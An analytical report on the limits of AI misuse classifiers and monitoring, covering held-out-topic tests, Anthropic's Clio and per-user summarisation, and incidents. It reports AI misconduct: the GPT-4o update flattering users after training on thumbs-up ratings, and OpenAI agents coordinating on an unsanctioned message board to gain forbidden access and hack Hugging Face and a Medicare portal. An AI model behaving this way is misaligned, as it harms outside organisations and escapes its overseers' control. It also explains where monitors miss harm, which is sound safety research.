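On social media as a whole, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a typical classifier would therefore flag about 48% of the violations and about 20% of the harmless texts. Kang and colleagues conclude that classifiers tend to trade more misses for fewer false positives. That may be true, but a narrow taxonomy would produce the same pattern, since the classifier would flag harms in its taxonomy and miss most others. Lowering the threshold for flagging would help if it were set too high, but not if the classifier scores unfamiliar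 harms the same as harmless text.

The F1 scores also need careful interpretation. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, and one that flagged half the items at random would have about 0.5. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 44% to 53% in every field and an F1 between 0.46 and 0.52, about the same as random flagging. Kang and colleagues note that its average F1 was higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's, and take this as evidence that larger models are not always better. But the smaller model may have got its score without recognising any of the harms.

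Across four generations of Llama Guard, average F1 on 23 categories of Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605. Misinformation improved especially sharply, from 0.045 to 0.692, while hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third generation and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Because Meta changed both the training data and the underlying language model between generations, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from covering more kinds of harm.

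### Leaving topics out of training

A more direct test is to remove every example of a topic from the training data and see whether the classifier still flags that topic. Islam and Surdeanu did this with WildGuardMix, a public dataset that sorts unsafe prompts into detailed topics. They picked four topics at random and compared a model trained without them to one trained on all the data. Both models only had to label each prompt safe or unsafe.

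| Topic | F1 with full training | F1 with the topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100% |

On three of the four topics, the model did about as well without the examples as with them. The small rise for violence is probably chance. On copyright, the score fell by 25 points to 62.2%. Islam and Surdeanu call this figure "accuracy" in their discussion and consider it reasonable for an unseen topic, but their table lists it as an F1 score. If all the copyright prompts in the test were unsafe, precision would be 100%, and the F1 scores would mean that recall fell from about 77% to 45%, so the model missed more than half of the prompts.

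The disinformation result may be due to a similar WildGuardMix topic, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which stayed in the training data. The model could have learned almost everything it needed for the omitted topic from those examples. Violence and fraud also share some vocabulary and hostile or deceptive intent with topics that remained, such as hate speech and cyberattacks.

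Copyright has less in common with the other topics. A request for the full text of a new novel may contain no threatening or dishonest words and may look much like a harmless request for a summary. Results from Islam and Surdeanu's model, which also marks the words that make a prompt unsafe, support this explanation. Even with full training, the model scored only 47.7% at marking words in copyright prompts, compared with at least 67.6% on every other topic.

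The same explanation fits the results of Feng and colleagues, whose guard model also did much worse on kinds of harm left out of its training. Several of those harms, such as flattery and insecure code, often contain no alarming words. A classifier seems to do worse on a left-out topic the less the remaining topics resemble it. Four topics picked at random from one dataset are too few to estimate how often an unlisted harm would resemble copyright more than disinformation.

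### Familiar harms in unfamiliar forms

A classifier can also miss a harm on its list if the vocabulary or format is new. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so obscuring a high one misleads people about how risky the asset is. A classifier trained on many examples of fraud might still not connect this request with them. On a test set labelled by experts in finance, medicine and law, Choi and colleagues' classifier outperformed WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. However, its training and test examples came from a similar process, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the style.

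The format of the input can cause the same problem. Many classifiers were trained on single prompts and responses, but AI systems now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and leave detailed logs. An attempt to leak private data may appear as a direct request in a chat or as one command in a long log. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public datasets and presented them in up to five forms: prompt, response, conversation, log of one agent and log of several agents. They trained a small classifier to treat the different forms of a case alike. On three tests with unfamiliar log formats or policies, its average F1 was 45 points higher than that of the model they started from, while its average on standard tests of prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points. The training data already included agents' logs, so the test logs were a new variety of a familiar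 format, and the classifier could still do poorly on a format missing from its training.

### How far a classifier reaches beyond its list

Zheng and colleagues argue that a classifier does not need an example of every possible misuse if it can reason about what a text means. Language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, including news reports, laws and arguments about what is wrong, before anyone trains them to detect misuse. Such a model may recognise that a plan would hurt somebody even if the misuse examples it was trained on never mentioned that kind of plan. This may be why Feng and colleagues' guard model still caught, on average, more than a third of the conversations with new kinds of harm.

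The opposing view is that the categories still limit what a classifier flags, however much the underlying model knows. Training teaches the model which distinctions matter to its developers, and it may learn to ignore all others. The Roblox model trained only on public data could presumably understand a remark about a politician, but it had no examples of such remarks being labeled violations. Feng and colleagues' guard model likewise caught none of the insecure code.

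The two positions partly concern different kinds of failure. Sometimes the classifier could recognise the harm but its policy does not cover it, and adding a sentence to the instructions may be enough, as it was for some of RSafe's errors. In other cases, the classifier does not connect the text with harm, and it probably needs examples or a more capable underlying model. Researchers could tell these cases apart by testing each classifier with and without a description of the new harm. If the description greatly improved detection, that would suggest the definition was the problem. RSafe's test came close to this, but it changed the whole taxonomy at once, so it cannot show which harms the descriptions helped with.

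Even this experiment would require somebody to describe the harm. Every category in these four studies came from an existing list, and the underlying language models had probably been trained on text about most of them. For example, Islam and Surdeanu's reduced training data left out copyright, but the language model they started from had learned from general text, which often discusses it. A misuse that nobody had yet written about would be missing from both the reduced training data and the general text. Tests on held-out topics therefore probably overestimate recall on unanticipated misuse. These tests also examine one prompt or conversation at a time, so they cannot measure recall on harm that is visible only across many conversations.

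## How unlisted misuse and harm from AI systems has been found

A spam campaign can consist entirely of requests that any honest user might make, so a classifier that checks each request separately has no basis for flagging any of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given its own accounts of two systems that look for patterns across many conversations by summarising them. Users' reactions, security alerts and searches of old records have revealed other harms, sometimes weeks after they occurred.

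### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sorts conversations by subject without a preset list of subjects. For each conversation, a language model writes a short answer to a question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

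An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each group and writes a title and summary. A large run produces thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them under broader headings, and analysts browse them as a tree or a map. They can colour the map to show, for example, how fast each group is growing or how safety classifiers scored it.

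To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Every artificial chat belonged to one of the categories by design, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how Clio handles conversations that fit no category. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so these end up under a title that describes the majority of their group. If a model writes the title after reading 50 of a group's 1,000 conversations, a single odd one has a 5% chance of being in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can group rare topics badly and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

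Privacy rules limit Clio further. In ordinary use, Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy protections, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. Anthropic's safety team runs Clio without the minimum size or the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results.

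### The spam network

Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, which draws on interviews with Anthropic staff, reports that one large group of conversations stood out as an "island" on Clio's map. The conversations came from many accounts that had all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that somebody was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them.

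The evidence was the number of similar requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 would ask for keywords on an obscure topic in a given week. Among 200,000 accounts, about two would do so. Fifty would be far too many for chance, even though each request would look innocent on its own. The cause could still be harmless, such as a teacher setting a whole class the same exercise, so a person has to look at the accounts. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone.

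Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases, one in which many accounts used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and another in which several accounts were reselling access to Claude. The safety team also ran Clio on political conversations before the 2024 American elections to look for unknown harms. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

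Anthropic's rules already forbade all of these activities, including coordinated abuse. The cases are good evidence that Clio can find known kinds of misuse in forms that individual conversations do not reveal, but weaker evidence that it can find a new kind of harm. The team also used Clio after Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped refine the safety measures, but they do not name a harm that nobody had expected.

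### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

Clio can also help check existing misuse classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged them. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

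Some groups had low ratings but many flags. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, apparently because these contain a lot of personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. According to Platformer, the safety team refined its classifiers after learning about the game.

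Other groups of conversations had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about role-play with sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable, since a group's title does not accurately describe every conversation in it. Claude may also have refused some of the requests.

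The model's rating, which Tamkin and colleagues treat as the correct answer, is itself an automated judgement. If the rating model and the classifiers both miss a harm, the group gets a low rating and few flags, so the comparison doesn't reveal the gap in the classifiers.

### Summarising each user's activity

Claude's ability to operate a computer created a related problem for Anthropic. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that analyzes a user's requests together.

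A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose click farms send a certain kind of request 1.1 times as often as honest users do. One such request is almost no evidence. But if 100 requests each provide the same independent evidence, the likelihood ratio is

1.1^100 ≈ 14,000.

If one account in 1,000 belongs to a click farm, these 100 requests raise the probability that this account belongs to one from 0.1% to about 93%. A monitor that labels each request yes or no before counting them loses this evidence, because it records 100 noes. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but in practice a user's requests are not. A software tester may also press the same button 100 times, so the monitor needs information about what the clicks were for.

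In the first stage of hierarchical summarisation, a language model summarises each request and its response in a few hundred tokens, the small units into which models divide text. Together, the request and response may contain images and hundreds of thousands of tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world effect. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall activity. The report describes possible harms, cites particular interactions and assigns a level of harm based on written guidance and examples. Staff use the level to decide which accounts to review.

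A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample is a useful precaution because a model will probably cite interactions that support its conclusion. But an account whose report doesn't seem to describe a violation does not get this check.

The two systems suit different patterns of misuse. Clio may group together all the requests from a spam campaign spread over 100 accounts, even if each account's report looks harmless. If one person commits fraud through a series of different tasks, a report on that person's account would include them all, while Clio may scatter them among several groups.

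### Ratings of 96% and 98%

Anthropic's safety staff compared summaries from the first stage with the original interactions, some from real use and some from internal tests that imitated misuse. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At those rates, an account with 200 interactions would have about eight inaccurate summaries and four incomplete ones. These errors should hardly affect the detection of a click farm, which repeats the same activity, but they could hide a harm that appears in only one interaction.

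The ratings do not measure how many harmful accounts the whole system finds. Sumers and colleagues also compared the second stage's harm levels with reviewers' judgements but give no figures. Completeness is especially hard to judge for an unanticipated harm, because a rater may not realise that an omitted detail was important.

The system's model is instructed to flag plainly harmful activity even if the written specification does not describe it. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the specification did not explicitly cover.

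They also write that the most harmful behaviour they had seen in real use, excluding known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. The attempted purchases therefore probably came from testers, or reviewers judged them less serious than they looked. The system still flagged something outside its specification, but the language model had almost certainly read about this danger before, as with the topics left out of classifiers' training. Sumers and colleagues use click farms to explain what the system can detect, but do not report catching one.

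### Reading a random sample

People could instead read a random sample of the conversations that classifiers did not flag. This does not rely on a model to detect anything, but finding rare harms requires a very large sample.

If a fraction p of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np).

If a fraction p of unflagged conversations are harmful, a random sample of n has about an exp(−np) chance of missing all of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, exp(−np) must be 0.05, so n has to be about 3/p. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the sample must contain about 300,000 conversations.

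| Conversations sampled | Chance of including a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 460,000 | 99% |

Reading 300,000 conversations at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The sample would contain an average of three harmful conversations, so staff would read about 100,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. Many would include sensitive personal or business information. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy and the scale of modern services as reasons not to have people review unflagged traffic.

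The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the harm when they read it. Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of displays. If reviewers missed harmful conversations at the same rate, the sample would have to grow to about 430,000 conversations. They might miss more if the harm were a thousand times rarer than those targets and nobody had described it to them.

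Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 300,000 would give 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 100,000. A service with a million unflagged conversations a day could still have up to about ten harmful ones every day.

A language model can do the first reading far more cheaply than people can. At Clio's published price, 300,000 conversations would cost about $146. That price covers summarising and grouping conversations, not a careful search for harm, but a model would still be far cheaper at ten times the price. If the model flagged all three harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones, staff would have about 303 to read, or five hours' work. They would also see far fewer private conversations. The result would depend on whether the model could recognise the harm.

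Minimum group sizes can cancel out the benefit of a large sample. Tamkin and colleagues used a million conversations to study how people use Claude. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a sample that size would contain about ten harmful conversations. Even if k-means put all ten in their own group, a minimum group size of 50 would remove that group.

Another way to reduce the work is to sample where harm seems more likely. If the harm is ten times as common in conversations that involve a new feature, a sample of 30,000 of those conversations gives the same 95% chance. Anthropic did something similar when it ran Clio on computer use and election conversations. But this requires guessing where the harm will occur, and the smaller sample gives no information about the rest of the service.

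### The flattering GPT-4o update

Some harms come from a change in the model itself and affect ordinary conversations. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

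OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed datasets | mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness |
| Safety evaluations | mainly direct harm by malicious users, but also answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing | experts' impressions of how the model behaved |
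| A trial with a small number of users | thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use |

None of OpenAI's release checks specifically measured sycophancy, although the company already knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o. Its researchers were also studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

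The results on the fixed datasets generally looked good, and people in the user trial seemed to like the new model. But the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, and it acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial was not an independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in it.

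Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a release of a few days could affect many of them.

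OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These should help it catch sycophancy again, but would not necessarily detect a different change in personality. Other measures do not depend on naming the problem beforehand. The company said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would block a release over poor behaviour even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, in which users could report whatever they noticed.

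### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

In 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during internal work. These incidents were not misuse by customers, so classifiers that check customers' requests were not the relevant monitor. The main dates are:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
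| OpenAI identified it | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the Australian government |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

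Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were involved, according to the technical report it published on 26 August.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. At first, nothing connected the activity to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in preserved files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies then realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

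### Earlier warnings

There were signs of trouble before the alert on 19 July. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and gain internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents' activity in the research systems. Responders traced the activity to the same type of test, but the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it.

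On 5 July, another alert came after an internal service failed. Responders took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made some changes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Axios reported on these early signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

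At least part of the delay therefore came from human review. Sensors had recorded suspicious activity and alarms had sounded, but the reviewers, like the staff at Three Mile Island, did not recognise how serious the situation was.

OpenAI also says it had been monitoring some models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, but had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as these tests. It does not attribute the delay to an incomplete list of threats, though it notes that agents' behaviour can take new forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. It has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, and plans to cover all work in which models can use tools.

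OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how well the system detects behaviour nobody has seen before.

METR did not check this claim. Its investigators worked with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes were outside their scope. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of agents' work. Even though the incident was over and they knew the relevant period, there was too much material for people to read in full, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

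### The Medicare portal

The other incident went unnoticed for much longer. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents presented to the Australian parliament. An earlier Information Age article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

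The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual medical histories, and described the impact as relatively minor.

OpenAI found the access in a review begun after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI could still look for it because it had kept records of its agents' actions. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a reason to search those records, and probably a clearer idea of what to look for. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

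OpenAI took another 29 days after that internal record to message Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the access.

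OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, but staff did not see it until the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the government announced it on 24 September, 97 days after the agent entered the portal.
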